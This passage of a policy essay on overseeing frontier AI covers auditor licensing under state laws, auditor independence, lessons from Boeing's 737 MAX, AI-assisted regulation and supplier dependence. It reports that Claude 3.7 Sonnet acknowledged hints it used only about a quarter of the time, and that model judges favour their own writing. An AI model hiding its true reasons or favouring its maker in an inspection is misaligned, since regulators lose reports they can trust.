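Illinois does not appear to license these auditors. It tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are hardly any for AI. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They were largely right, though they had an interest in saying so. The first Illinois audits may also happen a year before California registers any auditors. A weak auditor could therefore satisfy the Illinois law with a careful report on unimportant things, and the officials who read it would need enough expertise to notice.

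New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The act does not require audits, so New York does not have to decide who checks the auditors, but its own officials will have to judge whether the published plans are any good.

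A federal law could combine these pieces. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft under which the federal testing centre would license auditors, and large developers would have to use one twice a year. The centre would read the results and could discipline the auditors. The draft is much stronger than the White House accord, under which companies choose auditors whom no public body supervises. It would also add a lot of work for the centre, which receives $10 million a year.

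### Who pays the auditor

California lets companies pay the auditors who assess them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. But an auditor who reports problems may still not get next year's contract.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and have other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

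AI regulators could copy most of this. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators, and a public body could assign the evaluators. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but checking an audit of a frontier model would take people with skills like those at AISI.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The FAA, Amodei's preferred model, has delegated inspection for decades. The agency cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office of a little over 40 staff.

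The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it was pointing too high. The first version moved the tail surface only slightly. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, made it about four times as strong, and made it rely on a single sensor. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key FAA engineers did not. The agency also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

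In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". A House committee later found that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about the test, and found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

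The failures went beyond delegation. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and about three months after the estimate, a second MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the EU had done so.

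In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and manufacturers may not pressure them. The agency must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their approval. Manufacturers must disclose more about software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. Congress kept delegation because ending it would have required the FAA to hire a very large number of engineers.

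A panel set up by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's new structure had reduced opportunities to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions. An outside auditor is better placed to object than someone whose boss wants the product approved, which is a point in favour of Ball and Illinois over the internal teams in the White House accord. But MCAS was approved mainly because it changed after the regulator had reviewed it. AI models change far more often than aircraft, so audit laws need to make developers report any large gain in a dangerous ability as soon as they find it. Congress also had to strengthen the FAA to make delegation safer, so a state that delegates to save on experts may still need to hire them.

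### When to let an AI system decide

AI might reduce the number of experts a regulator needs. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which American courts and legislators developed to control expert agencies. Legislators know less about a subject than the agency they create to handle it, and the agency may drift from the purpose they gave it. An official who relies on an AI system has the same two problems.

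Caputo draws several rules from this. A legislature that delegates a power must say what the power is for, and must be very explicit if the question is a major one. Officials should therefore give an AI system a narrow task and keep the largest decisions, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept, under close human direction. The public should have a chance to comment, because people affected by a decision often know things the decision-maker does not. The system should also give reasons a person can review.

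When experts give reasons for their decisions, people with less expertise can check them. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. The agency had explained why it doubted the seat belts but had barely considered requiring airbags instead. The judges could spot this gap without knowing how an airbag worked.

An AI system could, for example, study the evidence and propose a level of ability above which developers must run extra safety tests. An official would then accept or reject the proposal. This seems sensible, provided the official has the time and knowledge to recognize and reject a bad one.

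The weak point is that courts expect an agency's true reasons, not a plausible story written afterwards, and AI models do not reliably report their true reasons. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints slipped into questions, it mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, and Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. Until they do, an AI system's explanation, however well written, is weaker evidence than a court would want. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and gives no measured results.

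### What public agencies have measured

Most published results concern office work. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Britain's business department found no good evidence that the time saved in its own trial made staff more productive. Some users analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without the tool.

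A test by Australia's corporate regulator was closer to regulatory work. In early 2024, staff and an AI model, Llama 2, summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know which summaries were which scored the staff's at 81 per cent and the model's at 47 per cent. Llama 2 is now very old, so a current model would probably do much better. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool for sorting responses to public consultations. It used the tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation and reported that the tool found much the same themes as officials had.

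Such tools could shorten the delays Pahlka describes, but only partly, because meetings and approvals would take as long as before. If a rule takes 48 months and officials spend six of them reading comments, a tool that does 90 per cent of the reading cuts the total to just under 43 months. We also can't tell from these trials whether AI helps a regulator notice a dangerous model.

Agencies also risk buying AI without knowing what they want from it. Pahlka says that when most American officials are asked how they might use it, they ask their vendors. She wants agencies to employ people who understand the agency's operations, most of whom would not need to know how to build a model.

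### Supervising a supplier

If regulators come to rely on frontier models, they will be buying from the companies they supervise. Governments already depend on companies they oversee, for example when they investigate Microsoft using Microsoft software or borrow from banks they regulate. But an AI model, unlike a spreadsheet, might be asked to assess its own maker's safety report. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models acting as judges tended to favour their own writing. Such a bias could distort an inspection even if nobody intended it.

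An evaluator who asks a company's model to help design a test of that model could also be revealing the test to the company. A government can accidentally cut off its own supply of AI tools. For example, an agency that had built its inspections around Fable 5 would have had to stop them during the 2026 suspension.

Regulators can reduce these risks fairly cheaply. They can use one company's model to examine another's, although models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. They can also run an open model on their own computers for sensitive work. Open models are slightly behind the best closed ones. This gap matters little for reading incident reports, but an open model could miss a flaw that only the newest models can exploit.

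Agencies that use AI tools also need people who can check the results. Suppose an AI system misses 5 per cent of the serious problems in companies' reports. If experts independently recheck 60 reports that contain such problems, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one problem the system missed. A small team could do this, but only if the agency had not replaced its experts with the system. Agencies could test how much they depend on a supplier's model by switching it off for a week each year and seeing which inspections stop.
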